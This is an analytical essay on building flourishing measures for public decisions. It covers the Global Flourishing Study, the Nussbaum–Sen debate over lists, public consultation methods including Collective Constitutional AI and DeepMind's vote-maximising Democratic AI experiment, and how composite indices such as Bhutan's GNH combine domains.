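The index mixes two of the accounts above. Researchers chose the six domains, as in an objective list, but within each domain people judge their own lives. The problem of adaptation therefore remains. If Mrs Clarke is content with her friendships, her health and her days indoors, she will score well on almost every question. On the character questions, a conscientious person may also rate herself lower than a complacent one.

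The index is also narrower than the definition behind it, which includes a person's communities and surroundings. VanderWeele and colleagues leave these out because they expect less agreement across cultures about what makes a good community or government than about what is good for an individual. They acknowledge that there is more than one way to divide up a life. Ruan and colleagues' six numbers, for example, include one for the natural world but no separate one for character.

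### The Global Flourishing Study

VanderWeele and colleagues used this index in a study that surveys more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and Hong Kong every year for five years. Gallup, the polling company, collected most of the first wave of data in 2023. The first results cover 202,898 people and exclude mainland China, where interviews took place later. In April 2026, the two universities behind the study released the first two waves to the public, as Baylor University announced in *World's Largest Study of Human Flourishing Opens Its Data to the Public* (2026).

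Besides the index, the study includes a question known as Cantril's ladder. It asks people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst, and to say which step they are on. Researchers often call the answer life evaluation. Lomas, Koga and colleagues (2026) compared it with the study's questions about life satisfaction and usual happiness in *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*. The table shows where five countries rank among the 22 places in the first wave, on these three questions and on the twelve-question index.

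| Country | Ladder | Life satisfaction | Usual happiness | Twelve-question index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sweden | 2 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| United States | 6 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Kenya | 19 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Egypt | 21 | 3 | 21 | 7 |

Richer countries score higher on the ladder, where the correlation with GDP per head is 0.58. The correlation is 0.05 for life satisfaction and −0.08 for usual happiness. These estimates are rough because there are so few countries, and the one for life satisfaction is compatible with anything from −0.38 to 0.46. Meaning tends to be lower in richer countries. VanderWeele told the Harvard Gazette that in every wave so far, richer countries have scored higher on life evaluation and financial security, while middle-income countries have scored higher on meaning, relationship quality and concern for others. Removing the two money questions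 from the index moves India up from 19th to 12th and Sweden down from 13th to 18th.

VanderWeele and colleagues warn against reading such positions as rankings, because translation and the use of a 0-to-10 scale differ between countries. Egypt's drop from 3rd to 21st between two similar questions is a reason to take the warning seriously. The Global Flourishing Study also includes no low-income country. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, which covers 162 countries from 2009 to 2019, found a correlation of 0.75 between its measure of flourishing and the ladder. New Zealand, Ireland and Australia ranked highest on that measure, whereas Australia is 16th of 22 in the Global Flourishing Study. But the three leaders on the ladder, Denmark, Finland and Switzerland, came only 13th, 22nd and 12th on the 162-country measure of flourishing. It is therefore safer to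 conclude that the order depends on the account of flourishing and the questions asked than that rich countries flourish less.

The choice of account also affects which of its own residents a city would help, and more than 90% of the variation in the three overall ratings is within countries. Self-rated physical health falls with age, whereas the twelve-question index stays at about 7.05 until people reach their fifties and then rises to 7.36 among those over 80. A program for the least healthy would therefore favour older residents, while one for people with the lowest index scores would favour younger adults. The tilt towards younger adults would be slight, because index scores vary much more within age groups than between them.

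National averages can also mislead a program about income and meaning. VanderWeele said that within countries, financially secure people tend to report more meaning in life, even though people in richer countries report less on average. A program that learned only from national figures might infer that cutting a poor resident's income would not harm her sense of purpose.

Some of the same researchers suggest that governments should replace Cantril's ladder with life satisfaction as their main single question. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) found that life satisfaction tracked the other eleven questions in the index better than the ladder did in all 22 places, by margins between 0.03 and 0.13 in the average correlation. The switch would probably change the rankings in the World Happiness Report,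 where Finland came first in 2026 for the ninth year running. An earlier analysis suggested that the ladder makes respondents think mainly of money and status.

The finding is consistent, but it supports life satisfaction only for people who already accept that the index describes a good life. Someone who thinks that income and standing are part of the best possible life has no reason to fault the ladder for its link with them. Life satisfaction also cannot represent the whole list, because its average correlation with the character questions is only 0.30.

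### Nussbaum and Sen on fixed lists

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, thinks the approach needs a definite list of capabilities. She defends ten central ones: life; bodily health; bodily integrity, which includes moving freely from place to place; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, or planning one's own life; affiliation with others; living with other species and nature; play; and control over one's political and material surroundings. She thinks a just state owes every citizen at least a threshold level of each, and that plenty of one does not make up for too little of another.

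Nussbaum argued in "Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements" (2003) that Sen's general appeal to freedom gives too little guidance. A factory's freedom to pollute conflicts with its neighbours' health, so a theory of justice has to specify which freedoms matter. A fixed list of capabilities also protects people with adaptive preferences, who have learned not to want what they lack, so Mrs Clarke is entitled to move about whether or not she asks to.

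Sen replied in "Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason" (2004) that he objects to theorists fixing one list for every purpose without public discussion. He does not object to lists themselves, and had helped to create the United Nations' Human Development Index, which uses a very short one. What belongs on a list depends on its purpose and on the conditions of the time. When India became independent in 1947, concentrating on basic schooling and health made sense, but the internet has since made access to communication important too. If theorists had fixed the list in 1947, it would have left no room for the public to learn this.

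The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests. Nussbaum describes her list as open to revision and leaves each country to set its own thresholds through its political process. But a program can't rank applicants without a finite list and an indicator for every item, and both positions have difficulty providing these.

Nussbaum's list is available from the first day, and it covers people who would never speak up at a consultation. But housing departments don't record practical reason or play, so someone must choose indicators for them, which reopens much of what the list seemed to settle. The thresholds also don't determine who should get the only available flat if Mr Ahmed falls below the one for bodily health and Mrs Clarke falls below the one for bodily integrity. Nussbaum may well be right that such conflicts are tragic because the state wrongs somebody whatever it does, but the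 office still has to choose between them.

The public reasoning Sen favours could address this case, for instance by deciding whether being housebound should count for more than daily pain. Sen also holds that people can agree that some options are worse than others without agreeing on a complete set of weights. That might be enough to rule out Ms Brown and leave a housing officer to choose among the rest. But discussion takes months and the office lets flats every week, so in the meantime the system will use somebody's list, quite possibly the software supplier's. The residents who have lowered their hopes most are also the least likely to take part in the discussion.

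A council could reasonably start with something close to Nussbaum's list and treat its thresholds as minimums, so that gains in one domain could not make up for a shortfall in another. Public discussion could then settle the indicators, who gets priority among people below a minimum, and the deadline for reviewing the whole list. This sides with Sen on the more important point, because the public could remove an item. Nussbaum would want the central items in a constitution, where a single bad year of local politics could not remove them.

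### Flourishing that users define

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from universities and the AI companies Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, tries to do without a common list. It argues that work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and goals, has concentrated on preventing harm and should also aim at flourishing. It compares alignment research to psychology, which spent most of the twentieth century on mental illness before it began to study what makes lives go well. The paper wants AI to support flourishing in a way that is "pluralistic, polycentric, context-sensitive, and user-authored", so that individuals and communities decide for themselves what a system should help them pursue.

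They most want to avoid paternalism, in which a system steers people towards hidden values and presents this as kindness. They distinguish consented guidance, where a user authorises the system to help her act on her own longer-term goals, from technocratic imposition, where somebody else sets the goals. They deny that this means satisfying every preference, however unwise. A user may choose a system that simply follows instructions, or one that holds her to a standard she has set herself.

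Results from the Global Flourishing Study show how easily a flourishing metric could cross that line. People who attend religious services more than once a week average 7.67 on the index, while those who never attend average 6.86. Married people average 7.34 and divorced people 6.85. Based on other research, VanderWeele and colleagues believe that attendance and marriage probably both contribute to flourishing. A program that maximised the index might therefore nudge residents towards church and marriage. This would be guidance for a resident who had asked for help returning to her congregation, but an imposition on an atheist, even if the program correctly predicted a benefit. The prediction may also be wrong, since married people in India and Tanzania score lower than single people.

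Consent of this kind suits a personal assistant better than a housing queue. The four applicants can each give an assistant different goals, but they have to share one rule for the queue. For shared decisions, Laukkonen and colleagues propose that communities adapt systems to their own values and that many legitimate bodies oversee them instead of one. Boroughs could then use different lists, but each borough's majority would still bind residents who reject its list. A person with adaptive preferences would also probably set herself modest goals. Laukkonen and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and do not claim to have solved such problems. A council could adopt part of it by letting residents set the aims of services that affect only themselves, such as what a home visitor does with the hour, and keeping a common list for what residents have to share.

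## Asking the public what should count

A council that wants residents to write the common list must decide whom to ask, what to ask them, and how much their answers will settle. Governments, charities and AI companies have tried very different methods, from a questionnaire open to a whole country to a program trained to win votes. It is fairly easy to learn which parts of life people care about, but much harder to learn how they would measure them or what they would give up when two of them conflict.

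### The British debate on what matters

In November 2010 the prime minister, David Cameron, asked ONS to work out how to measure the nation's well-being. Its statisticians first spent almost five months asking the public "What matters to you?" They issued a questionnaire, opened a website, handed out pre-paid postcards, held 175 events and ran a two-week discussion on Netmums, an online forum for parents. ONS's *Measuring what matters* (2011) reports about 34,000 contributions, roughly one for every 1,800 people in the country. About 7,900 of these were completed questionnaires.

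ONS reported that 7,250 people attended the events in its well-being debate, but Oman's *‘Free-text’ and ‘forced-choices’* quotes a later ONS publication that gives 2,750. The average event drew either 41 people or 16. Those attending included hospital patients, carers, schoolchildren and people in sheltered housing. However, CLES's *Well-Being Matters* (2011), a research briefing from the time, reports that most events targeted academics, practitioners and others already involved in the subject. ONS acknowledged that the debate was not a statistical exercise and that its findings did not necessarily represent the population. People with no interest in well-being statistics were probably the largest group missing, and more events of the same kind would not have brought them in.

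The questionnaire asked people to choose from a prepared list. When asked what mattered in their lives, they most often chose health; friends and family; their relationship with a spouse or partner; satisfying work and economic security; and the environment. A separate question asked which of these things should feature in measures of national well-being, and education and training replaced the relationship with a spouse or partner in the top five. Respondents apparently saw a difference between what matters to them and what the state should track. A council that asked only the first question could end up with a program to improve residents' relationships with their spouses or partners.

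People who wrote in their own words gave more varied answers. Many wanted more fairness and equality. ONS received many more comments about religion, especially Christianity, than it had expected. It had also expected comments about the environment, but most of these were about access to good local green spaces rather than wider environmental problems. Some young adults listed make-up, alcohol and fast food, and children mentioned computer games and eating breakfast.

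Somebody has to turn such answers into statistics. Queen Mary University of London's *is there more to well being than economics* (2011), a critical blog post, called the method haphazard because in an open debate an official decides which opinions are worth noting. The writer asked to see the responses but learned that ONS was not releasing them. If ONS had published them with the names removed, outsiders could have sorted them again and checked whether they found the same themes.

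ONS planned to collect possible measures from existing sources and from the debate, then put them through two rounds of selection. Its initial criteria included accuracy, comparability with other countries, a reasonably long run of past data and acceptance by experts. The second round added public acceptance and a requirement that measures respond to effective policies without being easy to manipulate. These criteria are sensible for official statistics, but they favour what statisticians already know how to measure and put public concerns with no past data at a disadvantage.

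The measure that has since most influenced spending appears to owe little to the debate. In April 2011, the month the debate closed, ONS added four questions to its largest household survey, including the life satisfaction question behind the WELLBY. ONS says it designed these questions using earlier surveys, commissioned research and advice from expert groups. The debate had more effect on later work, as ONS planned to test further questions on themes participants had stressed, such as relationships, leisure and a sense of community, and took up their call to measure children's well-being.

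More than a third of those who answered online preferred to see the results as a small selection of measures, more than a quarter preferred a large set, and fewer than a fifth wanted a single number. These respondents had volunteered to take part, and they were thinking about statistics to read, not an objective for software. Even so, a council should hesitate to cite a consultation like this one as public backing for a single score.

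One of the most common questions people asked ONS was what would happen in government as a result. ONS promised to work with departments and the Cabinet Office. One participant warned that the measures "should not be used by Government as a justification of its policies". A council that intends to put people's answers into a budget program should tell them before it asks, because knowing this might lead them to answer differently or decline to answer.

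ONS has since revisited the list, inviting comments on the measures between October and December 2022 (*Review of the Measures of National Well-being*, 2022). In February 2026 it introduced a streamlined framework, which *How the ONS is streamlining its approach to national well-being* (Heys, 2026) presents as part of going beyond GDP. As ONS scaled back its work on well-being, it cut publication of the full dashboard from four times a year to once. It also added a shorter quarterly set of seven measures to meet new international requirements: life satisfaction, trust in others, self-reported health, the share of young people outside education and work, GDP per head, trust in government, and greenhouse gas emissions per head.

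The seven headline measures match the public's answers only loosely. Friends and family came near the top of those answers in 2011, but the nearest headline measure is trust in others. People who wrote about the environment mostly wanted a good park nearby, while the headline measure is emissions. ONS describes the seven as "proxies or leading signals of change" that do not capture their domains in full, and it still publishes the longer set. However, an official who wanted a ready-made objective would be more likely to use the seven than the longer set. Each decision that produced the seven was defensible, but participants in the debate might not recognise the result as theirs.

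### The argument for coproduction

A perfectly representative sample would have solved only part of this problem, because experts did all the work after people had answered. Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), two of the researchers who defended the citizen's standpoint against the planner's, think the public should share in that later work too. They base their argument in *Democratising Measurement* on what philosophers call thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at the same time. To say that Mrs Clarke is flourishing on the third floor is to report facts about her and to judge that her life is good. Two statisticians could agree on every fact about her and still disagree about whether she is flourishing.

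Researchers can handle the value judgement in a concept like well-being in three ways. They can drop it and use "well-being" as a technical term for a certain survey score. They can make the judgement themselves and argue for it. Or they can leave it to a legitimate political process that includes the people whose lives the research may affect.

Alexandrova and Fabian accept the technical approach for highly theoretical work that is far from application. They think researchers who use it in work close to policy are evading responsibility. Officials will continue to read "well-being" as the name of something good, regardless of any footnote, and researchers should foresee this.

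One objection to letting experts decide what should count is that it can lead to coercion. Economists studying happiness in Britain identified mental illness as the strongest determinant of life satisfaction and recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, as the most cost-effective policy. Such advice can redirect welfare spending, and some officials may even make therapy a condition of unemployment benefit. People who could lose their benefits have a stake in whether life satisfaction was the right thing to measure.

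Advocates of life satisfaction reply that their measure is already democratic, because respondents judge their lives by whatever they consider important. Alexandrova and Fabian think this follows the letter of democratic legitimacy but not its spirit, because nobody asks respondents whether the concept fairly represents their view of well-being or whether a number can express it. A life-satisfaction question does impose less on people than a fixed list of domains would, but respondents still don't choose the question, even though they decide what matters in answering it.

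A more practical objection is that voters already elect people to make value judgements. Alexandrova and Fabian answer that elections and parliaments are ill suited to the meticulous work of building a measure. Their argument is convincing for the wording of a survey question, but less so for the choice of domains, which a council could debate in an evening.

One approach divides measurement into defining the concept, connecting it to a scale, and setting the procedures for collecting answers. People who live in the circumstances being measured know a great deal about what the concept should include and what filling in the form is like. Academics know the theories and the statistics, and staff who deliver the service know which questionnaires are workable. Everyone may comment on every part, and no group's expertise dominates.

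Critics may worry that lay participants will produce measures of poor technical quality. Alexandrova and Fabian concede that their model invites compromises, but they point out that without it, specialists can discard what patients value. In medicine, patients often help to draft a questionnaire about life with their illness, and specialists then test it statistically. They may drop an item about an ability that patients consider crucial because it has the wrong statistical properties. The case for keeping such an item is strong when a clinic uses the questionnaire to understand its patients, but weaker when a program will maximise the total score, because the program will exploit any item that responds to things it isn't meant to measure.

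### What thriving meant at Turn2us

Alexandrova and Fabian tried their approach with Turn2us, a national charity that helps people in Britain who fall into financial difficulty. It gives grants and runs an online calculator that people can use to find out which benefits they can claim. The charity wanted to know what thriving means for someone short of money, and how to tell whether its work helped.

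The project began with a survey in the charity's newsletter. About 1,550 users of its services answered. Respondents ranked several academic theories of well-being, which were described in plain words. They favoured theories based on mental states, capabilities, and psychological needs such as autonomy and supportive relationships. The idea that well-being means satisfying one's desires did not appeal to them. A good mood mattered less to them than a sense of purpose, freedom from anxiety or overall satisfaction with life.

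A working group of four people who had lived in financial hardship, five charity staff and three academics then took over. The members interviewed one another about thriving, and those who had experienced hardship received the London Living Wage, then £11 an hour. After 23 interviews, the academics sorted the material into themes, which the whole group debated and revised. The draft went to the charity's board and then to a workshop with another 12 people who had experienced hardship. Most of their suggestions were about the account's wording rather than its content. In a final survey, newsletter readers said whether they recognised themselves in the result.

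The group described thriving as a tree. The roots and soil are a person's means, including a secure income, health, time to plan, and freedom from racism and domestic violence. The trunk and branches are the process of finding out what kind of life suits her. The leaves and flowers are the signs that she has found it, such as supportive relationships, control over her life, growing skills and a sense of purpose. The image helps staff decide what a person is missing. Someone with a steady income who faces discrimination needs something different from someone who has found her calling but can't pay the rent.

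The participants with experience of hardship said very little about happiness or life satisfaction. They also raised the problem of adaptive preferences themselves. One woman said she would have called herself satisfied while living with an abusive husband, and only later saw that her life had not been good. This answers the worry that, if the public helps choose the measure, people who have lowered their hopes will write those low hopes into it, because some people in such a group will have come through the experience and can describe it. A group made up only of people who, like Mrs Clarke, have not come through it might miss the problem.

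The project was less successful as a source of metrics. Participants considered capability questionnaires too long for somebody in a crisis. The charity had already tried life-satisfaction questions and found them too insensitive to detect the effects of its help. A more promising idea was to ask whether people have the time, space and resources to plan for the future. But when Alexandrova and Fabian published, the group had no fully validated scale, and it had concluded that the charity's different activities needed different measures. A budget program could not have used the result, though it may well be more useful than a score to a caseworker deciding what to ask a new client.

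The charity's history partly explains who was missing from the process. Under the terms of its original endowment, Turn2us works overwhelmingly with people from professional and skilled occupations, such as lawyers, nurses and plumbers. Its coproduction lead recruited from a list of volunteers, looking for people with the time, flexibility and temperament to collaborate. Those criteria are understandable for a small group, but they can exclude people in the middle of a crisis, who have little time, and angry clients, who may have something important to say. The surveys were meant to correct for such gaps. Nearly a third of the newsletter's 5,000 or so recipients answered the first survey, but only 17 people answered the last one, which required them to read or watch an explanation of the finished account. They gave the account an average of about 4 out of 5 for reflecting their own experience,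 but 17 replies are too few to show that the charity's other clients agree.

It is also hard to judge from outside how much power the participants had. The academics believed their partners made the decisions, and said they sometimes felt like the partners' research assistants. Yet the academics analysed the interviews, the charity chose the members and chaired the meetings, and most participants kept to the sample interview questions they received. The participants also said they felt respected and able to make their points, and they resisted taking on the analysis and project management. People can evidently share power without everyone doing every job, as long as the participants can stop the project or change its direction. Everybody broadly agreed, so the process never tested whether they could.

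The What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Discussing co-production in wellbeing policy and practice* (2022), which summarises guidance by Alexandrova and Fabian, notes that participation is costly and slow, and that the resulting measures may suit only the people who developed them. If pensioners, young parents and homeless people each develop their own, a city dividing money among them has three measures with no common unit. Alexandrova and Fabian suggest starting small and generalising with experience, or using citizens' assemblies, which take less time. They also warn that any participatory method can become a box-ticking exercise, or public relations for whoever pays for it.

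### Statements and votes online

Online platforms can involve many more people than a working group while still letting them shape the agenda. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used one to ask roughly 1,000 Americans how a language model should behave. They called the project Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles that the model uses to check and revise its draft answers. Before this project, the company's staff had chosen the principles.

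The organisers used Polis, a platform where participants read short statements one at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to each other, so arguments can't take over the discussion. The software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements with support in every group. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so a typical participant voted on a small fraction of the statements.

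The organisers then removed duplicates, merged similar statements and rewrote the most widely supported ones as principles for training. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each version and reported that the model with the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics and did about as well as the other on language and mathematics. In 2024 it added a principle on disability rights, drawn from the project, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The public input had a small but traceable effect on a product, and the company decided what to adopt.

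The statements that failed are more informative for designing a flourishing metric than those that passed. One was that AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups to enter the constitution. A language model can handle most requests without a principle on that question, but a budget program needs one, because every division of £10 million between lonely pensioners and everybody else implies a position on it. If a council keeps only what all groups support, it will have a list of good things but no guidance on how to choose between them, and the software's builders will set the priorities instead.

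The project left out everyone outside the United States, although people around the world use Anthropic's models. A city could sample its own residents but would still miss people without internet access. Voting on single sentences also gives participants no chance to hear about a principle's drawbacks, or to change their minds after listening to somebody it would harm. The working group at Turn2us handled this kind of discussion well, but it had only a dozen members.

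### Training a system to win votes

Public input can also go directly into an AI system's objective. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, trained a system to divide money in whatever way would win the most votes, without anyone having to define fairness for it.

The study used a game for four players. At the start of each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of their 10 coins, while the others have 2 coins each and contribute both. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6. Three familiar rules would divide it as follows.

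| Rule | Richer player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: 1.6 times one's own contribution | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under strict egalitarianism, a player who contributes a coin gets only 0.4 of it back, so each player earns more by contributing nothing and sharing what the others put in, and contributions fall over time. The libertarian rule rewards contributing but preserves the inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player in the example gives 5 coins and gets back 2.5. In the experiments, such players did not raise their contributions as the others did, which left less money to share.

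Training a system on live players would have taken too long, so the researchers built simulated ones. They trained neural networks on data from pilot games to predict how many coins a person would contribute next. They also needed the simulated players to vote. In the pilots, the best predictor of a person's vote was her payout relative to the number of coins she started with. If *r* is the total of these relative payouts over a game, a simulated player prefers rule A to rule B with probability

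*p*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)))

With equal payouts the probability is 0.5, and if rule A pays 1 more it rises to 0.80.

The training used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn a higher reward. Here the program set each player's share of the fund, and the reward was the expected number of votes. The researchers simulated 512 games under the program's rule and 512 matching games under the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest of the familiar rules in their simulations. The program adjusted its rule 10,000 times. Real people then played under the new rule and a rival, and voted on which to play again for money. The researchers used these data to improve the simulated players and repeated the process.

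The program's final rule won 66.2% of real players' votes against strict egalitarianism, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one (the paper's own counts for the last contest add up to 53.8%). It resembled the liberal egalitarian rule but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It also won 63.3% of players' votes against 61 people whom the researchers had trained for up to an hour to divide the fund and paid £2 for every vote they won.

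The result against the liberal egalitarian rule depended on how unequal the players were at the start. The table shows the program's share of the vote.

| Coins for the three other players | Simulated voters | Real voters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 each | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 4 each | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 6 each | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 8 each | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 each | 51.9% | 64.5% |

Koster and colleagues report a combined share of 47.4% for the two most unequal conditions, a difference from 50% that could be due to chance. In the most unequal condition, most real players preferred the older rule, although the simulated players had narrowly favoured the program's. A budget program would face the same gap between predicted and real answers, which appeared here even though the researchers had thousands of pilot participants and could run the same small game repeatedly.

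### What a majority leaves out

Counting votes shows whether people prefer something, but not how much they stand to gain or lose. Suppose a new rule raises the relative payouts of three simulated players by 1 each and lowers the fourth player's by 5. By the formula above, the rule's expected total is 2.4 of the 4 votes, or 60%. If the fourth player's loss doubles, that total falls by less than a thousandth of a vote, because that player was already almost certain to vote against the rule. Maximising votes therefore gives a program almost no incentive to limit the losses of someone who is very unlikely to vote for its rule.

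The richer player in the game had some protection, because they could stop contributing. The researchers trained another version of the program on simulated players who cared only about their own returns, and it learned to pay mainly the three poorer players. Real richer players soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and everyone did worse. The main version beat this one with 57.2% of the vote. But a majority can still exploit people who have no contribution to withhold, such as care-home residents when a council cuts care-home budgets to please everybody else.

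Koster and colleagues consider the tyranny of the majority a less acute problem in their game, where the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, and suggest that builders could add constraints to protect particular groups. Somebody would then have to choose the groups and the constraints on grounds other than popularity, which would bring back some of the value judgement that the method was supposed to spare researchers.

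The simulated voters also had no opinions about justice and voted only on their own payouts. The real players' votes were mostly, though not entirely, self-interested too. Such votes show which rule people would like to live under, given their place in the game, but not what they think a good life consists of, which is what a flourishing metric needs. The real voters were well informed because they had played ten rounds under each rule, whereas residents cannot try out two budgets before choosing one. The players were also online workers in Britain and the United States, and the researchers recorded no personal details that would show who was missing.

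Koster and colleagues present their method as a way for researchers to find policies that people may like. They explicitly reject "AI government" and leave decisions about adopting the policies to human representatives. They gave the program no memory of earlier rounds so that people could inspect its rule as a simple chart. Policymakers would also choose the rival policies it has to beat. These safeguards are substantial, but they depend on the system being used only to draft policies. If a city let it set payments every week, people wouldn't have time to interpret each new rule.

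### Matching the method to the stage

An open consultation is most useful at the start, when the council can still add something it had not thought of. ONS did not expect so many comments about religion, nor did it expect people writing about the environment to mean the local park. The council should publish the responses and explain how it sorted them. It should not weight topics by how often they come up, because those who reply are not a fair sample of residents and many topics overlap.

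Coproduction is worth the effort when the council turns a topic into questions, especially for people whose lives the system could change most. "Good connections with friends" may mean different things to a widower, a teenager and someone recovering from an abusive marriage. A dozen people with enough time and a real say can find out what a standard question misses. They cannot speak for the whole city, so the council should take their draft to a larger, more representative group before using it.

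Voting on statements suits that check, provided the council recruits participants by random selection and helps people who are not online to take part. The vote would show whether the draft has support beyond the people who wrote it, and where residents disagree. The council should keep the divisive statements and debate them in public, because they involve choices it will have to make in its budget. Turning the answers into weights is a separate problem, as is deciding who has the authority to approve the final list.

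Residents' votes are most informative late in the process, when the council can show what two or three complete budgets would do to particular people. A program trained on simulated voters could help draft those options if it respected minimum protections for small groups. Its predictions should never replace the real vote, because even in a simple game it predicted the wrong winner where inequality was greatest.

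All of these methods would probably miss Mrs Clarke, who rarely goes out and whose niece fills in her forms. A home visitor could ask her the questions in person and write down her answers. The council would learn more by paying for a few hundred home visits than by adding several thousand people to an online survey.

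## Combining the answers into one measure

Asking residents what they care about gives a council a list, but a program that ranks budgets needs a single number for each one. The usual solution is a composite index, which weights several indicators and combines them. Building one requires combining domains, such as health and relationships, and also combining across people, who lead different lives and disagree about the weights. Each step has several reasonable methods, and the choice of method can change which budget ranks first, even with the same data.

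### Arithmetic and geometric means

Suppose a city can afford only one of two programmes and has forecast how residents would score under each on a scale from 0 to 10 (the figures are invented).

| | Health | Money | Relationships | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| Programme B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.67 | 5.65 |

A wins if the city uses the arithmetic mean, adding the three scores and dividing by three, but B wins if it uses the geometric mean, multiplying the scores and taking the cube root.

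The two means trade relationships against health at different rates. Under the arithmetic mean with equal weights, one point of relationships is always worth one point of health. Under the geometric mean, the rate depends on how much of each people already have. At programme A's scores, where health is 8 and relationships are 2, a small gain in relationships is worth a gain in health four times as large. At programme B's scores, it is worth a gain in health only 1.2 times as large.

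People who worry about lopsided results therefore tend to prefer the geometric mean. The United Nations adopted it for the Human Development Index in 2010, and the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a test of chatbots' answers, uses it too. The score *F* that Ruan and colleagues propose is a weighted arithmetic mean, and changing it to a geometric mean would make such offsetting harder but not impossible. A programme that scored 10 for health, 10 for money and 2 for relationships would have a geometric mean of 5.85 and would still beat B unless the measure also set a minimum score for relationships.

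The geometric mean also requires a scale with a meaningful zero. If the survey had numbered the same answers from 1 to 11, B's lead would shrink from 12% to 7%, while the gap between the arithmetic means would stay at a third of a point. On a scale that does start at 0, a single answer of 0 makes the geometric mean zero however high the other answers are, which gives that one answer a lot of weight.

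The order of the two steps can also matter. Suppose one resident scores 9 for health and 1 for relationships, and another scores 1 and 9. If the city averages across people first, it gets 5 for each domain and an index of 5. If it first takes each resident's geometric mean, it gets 3 for both and an index of 3. With arithmetic means, the order would make no difference. The index of 3 describes the residents better, since each scores very low in one domain. But the city can calculate it only if it has each person's answers to all the questions, which published averages don't include.

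### Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness (GNH) index is built person by person. It covers 33 indicators in nine domains, including health, education, living standards, community life and the use of time. Each indicator has a sufficiency threshold, which a person either reaches or does not, so income beyond the threshold adds nothing. A person counts as happy after reaching enough thresholds to make up 66% of the total weight. The formula is

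*GNH* = 1 − (*H* × *A*)

where *H* is the share of people who are not yet happy, and *A* is the average share of the weighted indicators in which those people fall short. If half the population is not yet happy and these people fall short in 40% of the indicators on average, the index is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.80.

According to OPHI's *Gross National Happiness*, a page by an Oxford research centre on poverty measurement, the index rose from 0.743 in 2010 to 0.781 in 2022, when the latest survey drew on about 11,000 respondents from every district. It stood at 0.756 in 2015. Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies' *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results* (2023) attributes the rise since 2015 mainly to housing, income, schooling, services and literacy, with some help from positive emotions, and adds that a number of indicators got worse. Analysts can find out which by splitting the index by domain, district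 or group, but few newspaper readers will. Asia News Network (2023) led with the claim that 93.6% of Bhutanese "report feeling happy". That figure apparently includes everyone who reached thresholds worth half the total weight, which is well short of the index's own line for happiness and does not measure whether people report feeling happy.

The thresholds prevent a few very rich people from raising the index, and they suit a country that wants everyone to have enough. But a program that maximised the index can favour a better-off resident over a worse-off one. Suppose one resident falls short in 40% of the weighted indicators and another in 80%, and a home visitor could fix an indicator worth 10% for either of them. Helping the second resident lowers the sum behind *H* × *A* by 0.10. Helping the first takes her across the 66% line, which removes her whole 0.40 from the sum, a reduction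 four times as large.

Bhutan's planners have judged new policies with a separate screening form rather than the index. Officials score a proposal's likely effect on about twenty factors drawn from the index's domains, where 1 means negative, 2 uncertain, 3 neutral and 4 positive. A proposal goes back for changes if its total is lower than it would be with every factor scored neutral. Because a negative effect lies two points below neutral and a positive effect only one point above, a proposal needs two benefits to make up for each harm. This trade-off rule is fairly cautious, but it depends entirely on officials' guesses about the effects.

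### Three groups and their weights

Bhutan gives its nine domains equal weight. A city that asked residents for weights would get a range of answers. Suppose its residents form three equal groups. Two groups give relationships a weight of 0.2, the third gives them 0.9, and each group splits the rest equally between health and money. The table applies these weights to the two programmes, using weighted arithmetic means.

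| | Weight on relationships | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.2 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Second group | 0.2 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Third group | 0.9 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Average weight | 0.43 | 5.40 | 5.57 |
| Median weight | 0.2 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

B wins if the city uses the average weight, but A wins if it uses the median (the middle answer when all are in order). A also wins a vote, two groups to one.

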